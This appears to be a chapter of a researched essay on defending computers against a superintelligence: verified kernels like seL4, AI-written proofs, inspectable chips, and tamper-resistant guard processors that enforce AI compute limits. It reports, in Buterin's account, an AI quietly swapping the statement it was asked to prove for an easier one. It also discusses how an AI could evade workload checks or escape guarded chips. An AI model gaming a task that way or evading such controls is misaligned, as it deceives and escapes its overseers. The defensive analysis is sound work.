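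seL4 has no file system, networking or device drivers, so software running on top of it must provide them. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". His group is building an operating system, LionsOS, on seL4 from very small components. One of its network drivers has 569 lines of code, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775. The group expects to finish verifying LionsOS in 2027. Anjana Rajan, a former White House technology-security official, warns in her summit keynote that the whole system may remain unpredictable even if each component behaves exactly as proved.

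Heiser is concerned with reliability and conventional attackers, so applying the proof to a superintelligence is an inference. It seems sound for the part that the proof covers, since the theorem holds regardless of who sends the requests. A superintelligence would presumably exploit the chip, the timing, the unproved software or the owner instead. The proof leaves defenders far fewer places to watch, but a superintelligence might well find a weakness in one of them.

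### The helicopter that attackers could not take over

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. One test vehicle was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt its mission computer on seL4 and confined less trusted software, including a copy of Linux that handled the camera, to separate compartments.

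In the summer of 2015, a team of professional attackers had six weeks to attack the helicopter. They started with control of one software compartment, which is more access than a real attacker could normally expect, but they could not break out of it or disrupt the aircraft's operation. Before the rebuild, such a team could have taken over the helicopter without much trouble.

DARPA repeated the challenge in public at the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference, inviting people to steal a drone protected by seL4. Heiser reports that nobody succeeded. The kernel has since gone into national security systems and electric cars made by the Chinese company NIO. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with seL4 since 2016.

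The helicopter exercise is useful evidence about the parts the proof does not cover, because the attackers were free to look for mistakes in the configuration or the surrounding software. But they were a few people with six weeks, so their failure is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that builds on seL4, argues in the summit abstracts that security means making an attack require so many resources that adversaries go elsewhere. That's a sensible goal against criminals and most governments. But an attacker that could run millions of copies of itself might easily supply those resources, and it could not go elsewhere if the system was the only thing in its way.

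### The argument that proof binds any intelligence

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that even a superintelligence could not prove a false theorem or do something that a proof has shown to be impossible. People could therefore accept programs from an AI they don't trust, as long as each program came with a proof that it met a specification people had approved.

The proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. For example, finding the two primes that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 in a few seconds. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid proof may take enormous ingenuity. To check one, a checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker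 for the proof system Metamath that is only 300 lines long. In their plan, the AI may write the program and the proof but not the checker.

They would build the checker into hardware that won't run a program without a valid proof. They want this first for nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then for the chips that run AI, and eventually for devices such as drones and machines that make DNA.

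The trusted base is larger than 300 lines, however, because the Metamath checker is written in Python and so also relies on a chip, an operating system and the software that runs Python. If any of these has a flaw that a specially written proof could exploit, a superintelligence would be the most likely author of such a proof. One remedy is to run several checkers written by different people. A false proof would have to pass all of them, which should be much harder unless they share a mistake. According to Lean (2026), whose proof language many mathematicians use, independent programmers have already written several replacements for its small checker.

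The specification is a more serious difficulty. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give guarantees about symbols, and that a guarantee about the physical world also needs an accurate model and accurate measurements of that world. For example, one proposal is that a DNA machine should run only with a proof of safety. To prove that a new sequence will not harm anyone, we would need a model of the human body far better than any that exists.

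Dickson is right about that kind of claim, but engineers could prove something more modest. One of the hardware rules that Tegmark and Omohundro suggest is a check on cryptographic signatures. A DNA machine could reject every order not signed by two licensed biologists, and engineers could prove that its program does this without having to model cells. The biologists might still sign something dangerous, by mistake or because an AI deceived them, so safety would depend on their judgment even with the proof.

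A proof must also account for the physics of the hardware, which *Provably safe systems* lists as unsolved research. Its proposals include limiting how far a real device can depart from its mathematical model, and proving that sensors would detect every physically possible form of tampering. The second would be extremely difficult, since an attacker may know physics that the designers don't. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a related objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

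Goertzel was discussing proofs that an advanced AI will keep to its goals. A proof about a defensive device is much less ambitious, because it requires no knowledge of the attacker's mind. The integrity theorem for seL4 covers every sequence of requests, including any that a superintelligence would choose. Tegmark and Omohundro's larger plan, to use proofs to limit what AI systems themselves may do, needs far more than a proof of this kind. They admit that neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, are probably too messy to verify, and hope that AI can turn what the networks have learned into ordinary code.

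### Why undecidability doesn't rule out a proof

Another objection is that such guarantees are mathematically impossible. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people.

The argument builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose we had a perfect test for whether a program causes harm. Given any program T and input I, we could write a new program that simulates T on I and then, if the simulation ends, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops on I, so we could use the test to determine whether any program stops on any input. Turing showed that this is impossible, so a perfect test for harm can't exist.

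The result rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer about *every* program, but people can still prove things about a particular program. For example, we can know that a program that only prints one word will stop, without solving the halting problem. Engineers can also design a program to be simple enough to prove things about, as the seL4 team did.

A checker can also avoid the problem by rejecting any program that arrives without a proof of safety. It will reject some harmless programs, but it doesn't have to determine whether every possible program is safe. A lock's owner can easily accept this, but it could be a severe limitation for someone who wants to run a useful superintelligence, because the most useful programs may be ones that nobody can prove safe.

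Tegmark and Omohundro make the opposite mistake when they argue that proof is the only path. *Provably safe systems* reasons that computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This is true in principle for a finite machine, because one could check every reachable state for a bad one. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, far too many to list. A device may therefore be safe even though the shortest proof of its safety is too long to write down. Without a known proof we have no guarantee of safety, but the lack of one isn't evidence that an attack exists.

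### AI that finds flaws and AI that writes proofs

AI has recently made ordinary software much easier to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its attention to security.

Mozilla credited the same model with finding 271 of the vulnerabilities it fixed in one release of its Firefox browser. The figure led to a dispute because Mozilla's public list of security fixes was far shorter. Part of the difference arises because Mozilla groups many bugs it finds internally under one entry. The list therefore understates the number of bugs, though the full count doesn't show how many an attacker could have used. People had examined Firefox closely for two decades and still missed many bugs.

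Mozilla argues, in a passage that Buterin quotes, that the number of defects is finite and that defenders can now find them all. This may be true of the flaws that current AI can recognise, but defenders who searched with one model could not know what a far more capable one might still find. They would need a proof to rule out any remaining flaws.

AI is also getting much better at writing proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5 per cent of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020 and that a Meta system reached 82.6 per cent in 2022. Those were mostly mathematical theorems. De Moura, the chief architect of the Lean language, reports in the talk *Lean* (2026) that a general-purpose AI did work closer to that on seL4 in February 2026. It rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved the new version correct, and that version also passed the library's tests.

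The theorem, as given in a set of Lean slides, is that if you compress any data at any level and then decompress the result, you get the original data back, provided there is enough room for the output. This covers every possible file you might compress, but not what happens if an attacker sends the program a damaged file designed to cause trouble. The theorem is also about the new Lean version, while most of the world's computers still run the C version.

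Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Because the proofs apply to compiled code, they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They cover only some security properties, so they are weaker than the seL4 proof, which covers everything in the kernel's specification. The paper is also a company's account of its own product. But verifying 123 libraries would have been impractical when a small kernel took 11 person-years.

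An untrustworthy AI can do this work, because the checker rejects bad proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, made this point before most of these results appeared, and expected writing the specification to become the difficult part. Buterin reports that he once asked an AI to prove a statement, and it replaced the statement with an easier one. The checker could not detect the change because it only tests a proof against the statement it is given, so a person has to read and understand the final statement.

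### Verified software that failed

Buterin is optimistic about AI-written proofs, but he also collects cases in which verified software went wrong. One case involves CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. In 2011, researchers found that it could produce instructions containing a number too large for the space available. The proof's description of the processor left out this limit because the designers assumed a later program would catch the error. Another case involves a related compiler that replaced one logical operation with another when writing out instructions. People found this fault by compiling randomly generated programs.

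The other two cases come from Cryspen, a company that produces verified cryptography. In November 2025 the engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that, given the same input, one of its libraries could produce different keys and signatures on different types of computer. Cryspen had not completed the proof for the part that contained the error. In another library, a malformed message could crash the program. Buterin attributes all four failures to developers verifying only part of the software or forgetting to specify an important property.

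A proof can even show an attacker a weakness. In 1979 Michael Rabin designed a cipher and proved that anyone who could read its messages could also work out the secret primes behind the key. He meant this to show that breaking the cipher was as hard as factoring. Ronald Rivest soon noticed that the proof also implied that an attacker who could trick the owner into decrypting messages of the attacker's choice could use the answers to recover the primes, and with them the key. The theorem was correct, but Rabin had proved it for an attacker who only intercepted messages.

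Some attackers don't need to send anything. Buterin mentions equipment that can recover a device's key from a few metres away by measuring electrical signals while the device encrypts hundreds of thousands of messages. Researchers have proofs against such attacks, but every proof assumes a mathematical description of what the attacker can measure, and it does not apply if the real attacker can measure something else. A superintelligence might find new things to measure, so keeping strangers' equipment well away from the device would be safer than relying on such a proof.

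To guard against mistakes in specifications, Buterin proposes stating the same intention in several ways and proving that all the versions agree. For example, a programmer could write a fast version of a program and a slow, readable one, prove that they always give the same result, and ask ten friends which properties the program should have. This should catch many accidental omissions, but it would be less effective against a mistake that everyone makes. Buterin accepts that ten provably equivalent versions of a program could share the same fatal flaw.

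Vitalik Buterin expects software to divide into a small secure core and a large insecure edge. The edge can contain hastily written code if the core gives each part only the permissions it needs. One of his examples of a core is an operating-system kernel, and seL4 already works this way. According to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*, he now thinks that AI makes it both possible and necessary to verify entire programs, including the parts that their developers don't consider critical to security. He also warned that a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important. A superintelligence could read such a definition more carefully than the people who wrote it, which is a good reason to prefer devices whose purpose can be fully described on one page.

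## Computers whose owners can inspect the chips

The proof of seL4 assumes that the chip works correctly, which an owner usually cannot check. The owner also relies on a compiler written by strangers to translate other programs. If somebody has tampered with the chip or the compiler, even a proved program may do things that its proof rules out. Programmers have good ways to check a compiler, but checking a chip is much harder. Much of the practical work on checking chips comes from Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an engineer who designs computers that their owners can examine.

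### A compiler that hides its own corruption

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the compiler problem in a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler is itself a program, and programmers usually translate each new version with the previous one. Thompson described a corrupted compiler that recognised two programs as it translated them. It added a secret password to the program that checks passwords, and it added both tricks to any new version of the compiler. The attacker could then delete the tricks from the source code, the text that programmers read, and every later version would still contain them, though nobody could find them by reading the source.

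Reproducible builds are a partial answer. In a reproducible build, the same source always produces the same binary, bit for bit, so volunteers can build a program separately and compare hashes, which are short strings calculated from a file that change if any bit of the file changes. As Huang explains in *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, this lets people rely on experts' review of the Linux kernel's 25 million lines when they run their own copy. Comparing hashes exposes an attacker who tampers with one company's build machine, but it doesn't expose Thompson's compiler if all the volunteers use it, because they will all get the same corrupted binary.

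David A. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to deal with that case. Suppose we suspect compiler A and have its source code. We first compile that source with an unrelated compiler, B. The result, B1, has different bytes from A but should do the same job, since both came from the same source. We then use B1 to compile the source again. If A does not contain Thompson's tricks, the output should match, bit for bit, what A produces from that source. If it does, the two outputs will differ, unless B contains the tricks too.

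The method assumes that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, and it shows only that the binary matches the source, which could still contain a flaw. But to defeat this check, a superintelligence would have to corrupt every compiler the owner might choose as B, including old ones stored on discs since before the AI existed.

### Why a chip has no hash

These comparisons all run on hardware, and a corrupted chip could produce the same hash for two different files. Huang argues that nothing like a hash exists for the hardware itself. After helping to build Novena, an open-source laptop, he came to think that open hardware deserves no more trust than closed hardware. The published design describes the chip that the factory should have made, not necessarily the one the owner received. Couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers may all have handled the chip on the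 way, and a stranger can buy a device, alter it and return it to the shop for resale.

An electron microscope can show a chip's transistors, but only after a technician has taken the chip apart, which destroys it. One type of X-ray imaging leaves the chip intact, but it needs a high-energy physics laboratory and takes about three hours to image 20 cubic microns, according to Huang's *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*.

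Engineers call a malicious alteration to a chip a hardware trojan. In *IRIS*, a talk from December 2024, Huang estimates that a trojan of only 10 to 100 logic cells, the small circuits that make up a processor, could let a program bypass the processor's memory protection. seL4 relies on that protection to keep programs apart, so its integrity theorem would no longer hold for a machine containing such a trojan, even though it would remain true of the mathematical model.

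### Precursor and its reprogrammable chip

Huang's first solution was Precursor, a handheld computer that he and Sean "xobs" Cross offered to the public in 2020. Instead of a conventional processor, it uses a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which DSHR's Blog (2020) describes as generic hardware that becomes a processor when someone loads a design into it. The owner can compile the processor from source code, much like a program.

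This makes an attack at the factory harder, because the attacker has to alter the chip before knowing what it will be used for. Silicon Exposed (2014), a blog on chip security, makes the same point about FPGAs in general. Huang adds another obstacle by having the software place the processor's parts at random each time someone compiles the design. Suppose an attacker has altered one logic block in a thousand, and the attack works only if one particular part of the processor lands on an altered block. The attack then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working on any given device. To do better, the attacker would have to alter so much of the chip that, in Huang's view, an X-ray would show the difference in size.

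Random placement doesn't protect the parts of an FPGA that can't move, such as the circuits that load the design. Being reprogrammable is also a weakness, because an attacker who remotely gained control of the loading process could replace the processor itself, which isn't possible on a chip with fixed circuits.

Huang tries to make the whole device inspectable, because checking the processor would achieve little if the keyboard secretly recorded every keystroke. The keyboard consists only of switches and wires, so the owner can inspect it by holding it up to a light. The black-and-white screen has transistors large enough to see with a cheap USB microscope. He also limits the device's functions, since each one adds parts to check. The original plan covered private text and voice chat, login codes and digital currency, with no web browser or app store.

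Computers that owners can inspect this way are slower and more expensive. Precursor's processor runs at 100 MHz, according to *The Precursor*, an article on the electronics site Hackster. Crowd Supply, which sells the device, says its raw computing power falls between that of the Palm m515 and the Treo 600, two handhelds from the early 2000s. Liliputing's *Precursor open mobile hardware up for pre-order for $450 and up* lists the launch price as $450 for the first fifty buyers and $512 for later ones. Huang keeps his own passwords on a Precursor, but he acknowledges that FPGAs make it expensive. A dedicated security chip would be far cheaper, but owners have no way to check it.

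### Looking through the back of a chip

IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) is Huang's method for inspecting a chip without damaging it. Silicon blocks visible light but lets infrared through at wavelengths of about 1,000 nanometres and longer. Huang (2023) shines light of about 1,050 nanometres at the back of a chip already mounted on its circuit board and photographs the circuits with a lightly modified digital camera. A manually adjusted version costs under €300. An automatic version costs about €5,000 and scans a whole chip in minutes, so a few people with that version could publish reference images for everyone else.

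The maker has to design the chip for inspection. IRIS needs the back of the chip to be bare silicon, preferably polished, and it doesn't work on chips sealed in plastic.

The wavelength of the light limits how much detail the images can show. A lens in air can't separate features much closer than half a wavelength, or about 525 nanometres here. Huang's images have about 4.75 pixels per micron, so each pixel covers about 210 nanometres. On chips made with the old 130-nanometre process, individual logic gates are large enough to count. On 22-nanometre chips, a gate may be only a few pixels wide, and IRIS can put an upper limit on the number of hidden gates, equivalent to a couple of dozen flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). IRIS can't show single transistors or wires on either kind of chip.

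Huang sorts alterations by the cost of the tools needed to detect them in the usual way, and compares what IRIS can do.

| Alteration | Usual cost of detection tools | With IRIS |
|---|---|---|
| A counterfeit or substituted chip | Under $1,000 | Visible |
| An added block, such as one that records network traffic | $1,000–$10,000 | Easy to see against a reference image |
| A small addition of 10 to 100 logic cells | $10,000–$100,000 | Probably detectable |
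| Changed wiring with no added gates, such as a change that weakens a cipher | Over $1 million | Invisible |

IRIS also misses trojans that an attacker makes by changing the chemical treatment of existing transistors.

Electrical tests can fill part of the gap. Most chips contain test circuits that feed in patterns of bits and check the results, which can reveal wrong wiring. A trojan could defeat such a test by behaving correctly while it runs, but this would take extra gates, and IRIS limits how many extra gates can go unnoticed. Huang says the two checks together still give only a probability that a chip has no trojan. He hopes somebody will find a mathematical proof that no trojan can escape both. Chip makers would also have to publish their test patterns, which they normally keep secret.

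### Baochip, a cheaper chip made for inspection

Huang designed the Baochip-1x chip with IRIS in mind. *Baochip-1x* describes how he got it made without investors. Crossbar, a company designing a 22-nanometre security chip, wanted his advice on open source. In return, he asked to put processors of his choice in some unused space on the chip. His main processor runs at 350 MHz, more than three times Precursor's speed, and the chip has 2 MiB of working memory and 4 MiB of permanent storage.

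Huang calls the design "mostly open". The public can read the source code for the parts that compute on data, but not for the internal data bus, the USB interface or the analogue parts, such as the voltage regulators. He argues that the closed parts act as wires, so testers can check that whatever goes in comes out unchanged. He admits that such tests can't prove there is no back door. The silicon also contains a proprietary Arm processor, which is there for Crossbar's version, and Baochip owners have to trust that it stays switched off.

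CNX Software's *Dabao board features open-source hardware Baochip-1x RISC-V MCU (Crowdfunding)* (2026) lists an evaluation board with the chip at $9.50, with deliveries due to start by the end of June 2026. The board has no keyboard, screen or case, so the price isn't comparable with Precursor's. According to Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, the campaign closed in March after raising $37,038, enough for roughly 4,000 boards at most. By July, Crowd Supply's page listed the board as unavailable. Huang expected a few thousand chips from the first production run and more late in 2026.

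An inspection of the Baochip shows how far IRIS can narrow the search for a trojan. A designer could hide several kilobytes of memory in a chip this size without noticeably changing its dimensions or power use, and software could not find it. Huang (2026), in *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*, concludes that infrared images rule this out, because even the smallest block of memory is far larger than the smallest detail the camera can resolve. An attacker could hide a few dozen bytes at most, and only with privileged access to the factory. A 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, and Huang accepts that the space could hold a copy of one, though the attacker would also have to hide the circuits that put it there and use it.

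### How many chips to check

A buyer with a large batch can inspect a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose that someone has altered 1 per cent of the batch and that inspection always detects the alteration. Each chip in the sample has a 99 per cent chance of being unaltered, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip among 300 is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If inspection detects an altered chip only some of the time, the formula becomes

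1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ,

where p is the altered share of the batch, d is the chance that inspection detects an altered chip, and n is the number of chips checked. With a detection rate of 50 per cent, the chance of finding one falls to 78 per cent, and the buyer would have to check about 600 chips to get back to 95. At 10 per cent, the chance is only 26 per cent and the buyer needs about 3,000 chips. If the alteration is invisible to IRIS, d is zero and no sample is large enough.

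False alarms also cause trouble. If inspection wrongly flags one good chip in a hundred, a sample of 300 that contains three altered chips will produce about three false alarms. The buyer then has to check each flagged chip with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip.

The attacker also chooses p, the fraction of chips altered. A superintelligence that wanted one person's key might alter a single chip in a million, and a sample of 300 would have a 0.03 per cent chance of including it. Sampling defends against widespread tampering, but anyone who might be a target has to inspect the chip they will actually use. IRIS makes this possible because it leaves the chip intact, which is its main advantage over destructive methods.

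If the factory altered every chip in the same way, comparing the chips with one another would not reveal the change, so the buyer would have to compare a chip with the published design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking whether a scanned chip matches its design code as an unsolved problem.

### Buterin's case for openness at every layer

In a September 2025 essay, Vitalik Buterin argued that people now depend on computers for their conversations, money and health, and will soon depend on them for much of government and perhaps for devices connected to the brain. If people can't check these machines, they have to judge them by whether people they trust built them, which shuts out everyone else. He therefore wants software, hardware and even biological technology to be open, so that anyone may read and reuse the designs, and verifiable,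 ideally by the users themselves.

Huang's work shows why hardware needs both an open design and chips that owners can inspect. An open design is little use to an owner who can't check that the chip matches it. If the design is secret, even a perfect scan of the chip would show only that the factory had made what the company ordered, which might include a back door.

Huang was thinking of government surveillance, so applying his work to a superintelligence is an inference. The inference seems strongest for chips with fixed wiring that people made and inspected before any such AI existed, because no message can change that wiring. It is weaker for chips made later, when an AI might control the factory's computers and know what the inspectors' cameras can't detect.

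### Factories, leaks and attackers who read the design

Very few factories can make modern chips. The Baochip comes from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and Huang estimates that it could take more than a decade to build up an open-source industry able to sell competitive chips of this kind. During one shortage, the price of FPGAs on the open market almost doubled, according to Crowd Supply's *Xous Book, Stocking Forecast, and Xous 0.9.8 Release Notes*. An attacker that captured or destroyed a few factories could leave people without new chips, however good their inspection methods were.

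A chip can match its design and still leak secrets through its electrical signals. After Huang announced the Baochip, a reader who had studied the published code wrote that Crossbar's encryption circuit seemed to use a protection that researchers had known since 2005 to leak in this way. Huang replied that he had not reviewed that circuit and that the reader could well be right. His own encryption software mixes in decoy operations, and he wants outsiders to attack it to test how well this works. Crossbar has since published a response about its design choices. Huang's talk does not cover devices that an attacker has seized, because he thinks nobody can protect them. Designers of tamper-responding hardware, which erases its keys when someone opens it, are more hopeful.

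Inconvenience may matter more than either of these problems. Huang recognises that most people will not buy a slow device and then spend an afternoon photographing its chip. He hopes that a few inspectors will be enough to deter attackers, who currently run almost no risk of getting caught. This is plausible if the attacker is a company or a government with a reputation to protect. A superintelligence might care much less about exposure, particularly if it expected to win before anyone could respond.

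The remaining objection is that an open design helps attackers find flaws. Huang says that open chips tend to score worse under the certification schemes that banks and governments rely on, because a published flaw is easier to find and exploit. But the reader's discovery shows that openness also helps defenders, and secrecy would probably not stop a superintelligence for long, since it could steal the design files or have someone take a chip apart. The objection is stronger for chips than for software, because owners can update a program but can't correct a flaw in fixed silicon. Owners of an FPGA can load a corrected processor, so an FPGA may be worth its higher price for the few devices that guard the most important keys.

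## Sealed guard processors on AI chips

Unlike Huang, designers of guard processors for AI hardware have to try to protect a computer that an attacker has seized, because the most likely attacker is the owner. The largest AI models need thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic. A company or country that had promised to limit its AI training could secretly break that promise in its own data centre.

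Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposal to make such promises checkable. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, describes a design with two parts. A guarantee processor beside each accelerator monitors the accelerator's work and can stop it if it breaks agreed rules. A secure enclosure around both either shows that someone has opened it or disables the accelerator when opened. The guarantee processor's design would be public so that rival states could check it for back doors.

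Petrie and Aarne assume the attackers are companies and states, so applying their design to a superintelligence is an inference. The guards would limit how much computing power anyone could use to build an AI, and might let people switch off the chips it ran on, but they would not keep it out of any system.

### Checking a workload

One accelerator's work reveals little, because nearly all AI computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. The guard must also monitor how data moves between accelerators, so Petrie and Aarne favour putting it where data enters and leaves, for example in place of the network card.

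Suppose the rules cap a training run at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a rough measure of how capable the resulting model will be. Each guard lists every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it holds, with a count of operations for each. When an accelerator sends data, its guard attaches the list. The receiving guard adds any accelerators missing from its own list and keeps the higher count for any that appear on both. The sum of the counts is the total computation that could have influenced the data.

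A single running total would count some operations twice. If one accelerator does 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which does 1,000 more and passes it back, the first would add 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Keeping a separate count for each accelerator gives the correct total, 3,000. For a million accelerators, the list of counts takes up only about 30 megabytes.

An owner might split a large training run into stages and bring the half-trained model back in as if it were new data. To prevent this, the guards could refuse outside data unless an auditor had vouched for it or it had been on record for three months. Reaching 10²⁷ operations would then take ten runs and nine three-month waits, or more than two years.

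For more complicated rules, the developer would describe each operation as it happened, and the guard would recompute a random sample. Petrie and Aarne want a guard with about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, enough to recheck roughly one operation in 200. If the developer misdescribed 1,000 operations, the chance of the guard missing all of them would be 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. A superintelligence would have the same chance of going undetected unless it could predict the sample.

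A superintelligence would do better to describe its work honestly and design it so that it didn't match the rules' definition of forbidden work. Petrie and Aarne expect that someone openly breaking the rules could keep altering a forbidden workload until an automatic classifier passed it. Aarne and Petrie (2025) also acknowledge, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, that whether a calculation is dangerous often depends on what somebody does with the result. A chip can't detect how the result is used. A cap on arithmetic is much easier to enforce because the guard only has to count operations, but it becomes less effective as programmers learn to build more capable models with less computation.

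### Changing the rules

Rules about AI go out of date quickly, so the guard has to accept new ones without letting the owner write them. If the parties agree to lower the cap, for example, each approver, such as a state or an international body, signs the new program with its private key. The guard already holds the approvers' public keys. It ignores duplicate signatures and those from unknown signers, and installs the program only if at least k of the n approvers have signed. This is a threshold scheme, but unlike in secret sharing, each approver has a complete key.

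An update can also change the list of approvers. This is useful if a key leaks, but an attacker who captured k keys even briefly could permanently remove all the other approvers.

An owner who disliked an update might not install it. The guard would therefore need a new licence at regular intervals, and each licence would specify the oldest version of the rules still allowed. If the licence ran out, the accelerator would stop. Staff could carry licences in by hand, so the chips would not need an internet connection. With three-month licences, an owner could put off an update for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but give operators more work.

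### Opening the enclosure

A tamper-evident enclosure only shows that someone has opened it. It might have seals that are hard to replace, with cameras pointed at the racks, as in the monitoring of nuclear materials. The next inspector finds the broken seal and reports it. Some Cold War seals could be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

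A tamper-responding enclosure reacts to a break-in automatically. Drilling through the wall breaks a fine conductive mesh, and sensors detect the change in the mesh's electrical properties. A battery keeps the sensors running if someone cuts the power first. The circuit can then erase the secret keys, permanently disable the accelerator, or do both. To disable the accelerator, designers could include capacitors that discharge into the chip, thousands of one-time switches built into it, or a coating that burns through its circuits.

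Designers could also calculate the key from the mesh's electrical properties, so that breaking the mesh would destroy the key and no battery would be needed. But measuring the mesh may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. Losing the key would stop the accelerator only if it needed something encrypted with the key, such as its basic software. One disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak that software and make every opened accelerator usable again.

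Heat and repairs complicate both kinds of enclosure. An accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the wall to cool it. Hardware also fails often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and it traced 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to hardware. An enclosure that nobody may open would need spare accelerators inside.

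### Detecting a breach and preventing one

Which kind of enclosure people need depends on what the guard is for.

| Purpose | What the enclosure must do | Devices an attacker must defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Check that past work followed the rules | Show that someone opened it | Many |
| Bind the owner to rules in future | Disable the accelerator before anyone can remove the guard | Thousands or even millions |
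| Keep a model or other secret from thieves | Erase the keys before anyone can read them | Possibly one |

Detection is enough when inspectors can visit and somebody can still respond to what they find. Between two states it may even work better than prevention. Aarne and Petrie model a treaty in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning an AI race is worth W. If d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first side to cheat wins it, cheating pays only if

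W × (1 − d) × p > 1.

With W at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent, a cheat would need more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. That threshold depends heavily on W, and falls to 56 per cent if winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement. A treaty based on detection keeps p, the chance of winning, low because the other side can abandon the limits as soon as it discovers the cheating. Under a treaty enforced by the chips, however, a state that secretly freed its own chips would have a head start while everyone else's stayed locked.

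The model applies only if the injured side survives long enough to respond, which is doubtful when the cheat is a superintelligence. If an AI copied itself from a guarded chip to an unguarded one, the inspector would learn from the broken seal only that the AI had escaped. This would be the kind of theft in the table's last row, for which defeating one device may be enough. Guards seem much better suited to preventing people from assembling the computing power for a superintelligence than to containing one that already exists.

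### Provable logic in a doubtful box

Aarne and Petrie think formal verification could cover the guard's software and the logical design of its chip, and suggest open projects such as seL4 could supply some of the parts. They are much less confident about physical protection, which they call a less established science than cryptography.

Manufacturers tend to keep their tamper protections secret, so outsiders can't easily judge them. By Petrie and Aarne's count, only four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, had the top rating under the American standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures, at a cost per device they can't estimate. Later in 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers defeated protections in widely used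 commercial secure processors.

Someone could also sabotage the guards before they leave the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in 1,000 and taking detailed images of at least some of the chips. An attacker who slipped 1,000 altered devices into production would have about a 63 per cent chance of being caught, but one who needed only a single altered device would almost always go undetected.

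Two states that distrust each other could each supply a guard processor, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. A back door in one processor would not be enough to break the rules. But either state could stop the accelerator by making its own processor give the wrong answer.

A prototype that existed by April 2025 monitored an accelerator by precisely measuring its power use, but it was far short of the full design. Petrie and Aarne thought an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million could develop a working version with a tamper-evident enclosure, which could be deployed in two to four years if it was easy to fit to existing machines. Building guards into new accelerators and waiting for them to replace the old ones would take about four to eight years. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues warned that people could probably get round such devices until research had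 advanced considerably, and that many of the technologies had not yet been built or stress-tested. They therefore proposed combining the devices with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, which need no new hardware.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

In January 2025, Buterin proposed a simpler use for a guard chip. Every piece of industrial-scale AI hardware would contain one, and the hardware would keep running only if it received a signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The aim was to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI seemed close to causing a catastrophe. He offered the plan as a fallback in case making people liable for the harm their AI does proved too weak.

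The signatures would not name any particular device, so the same three signatures would authorise every chip in the world or none. Buterin likes this because governments usually exempt their armed forces from safety rules, and he thinks militaries are the most likely source of a disaster. With a shared signature, nobody could keep a favoured laboratory running while the rest stopped. He would not apply the scheme to consumer hardware, and he expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending it to laptops.

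If the bodies decided to stop the chips the day after a weekly signature took effect, the hardware would still run for another six days, which could be far too long against a superintelligence. An attacker who controlled all three keys for an hour might also produce years of weekly signatures in advance and hide them until needed. Buterin suggests that the chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would at least expose the hidden signatures when someone used them.

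Buterin says his plan has holes and is only a temporary measure. He estimates that in five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today.

### Capturing a quorum and blocking one

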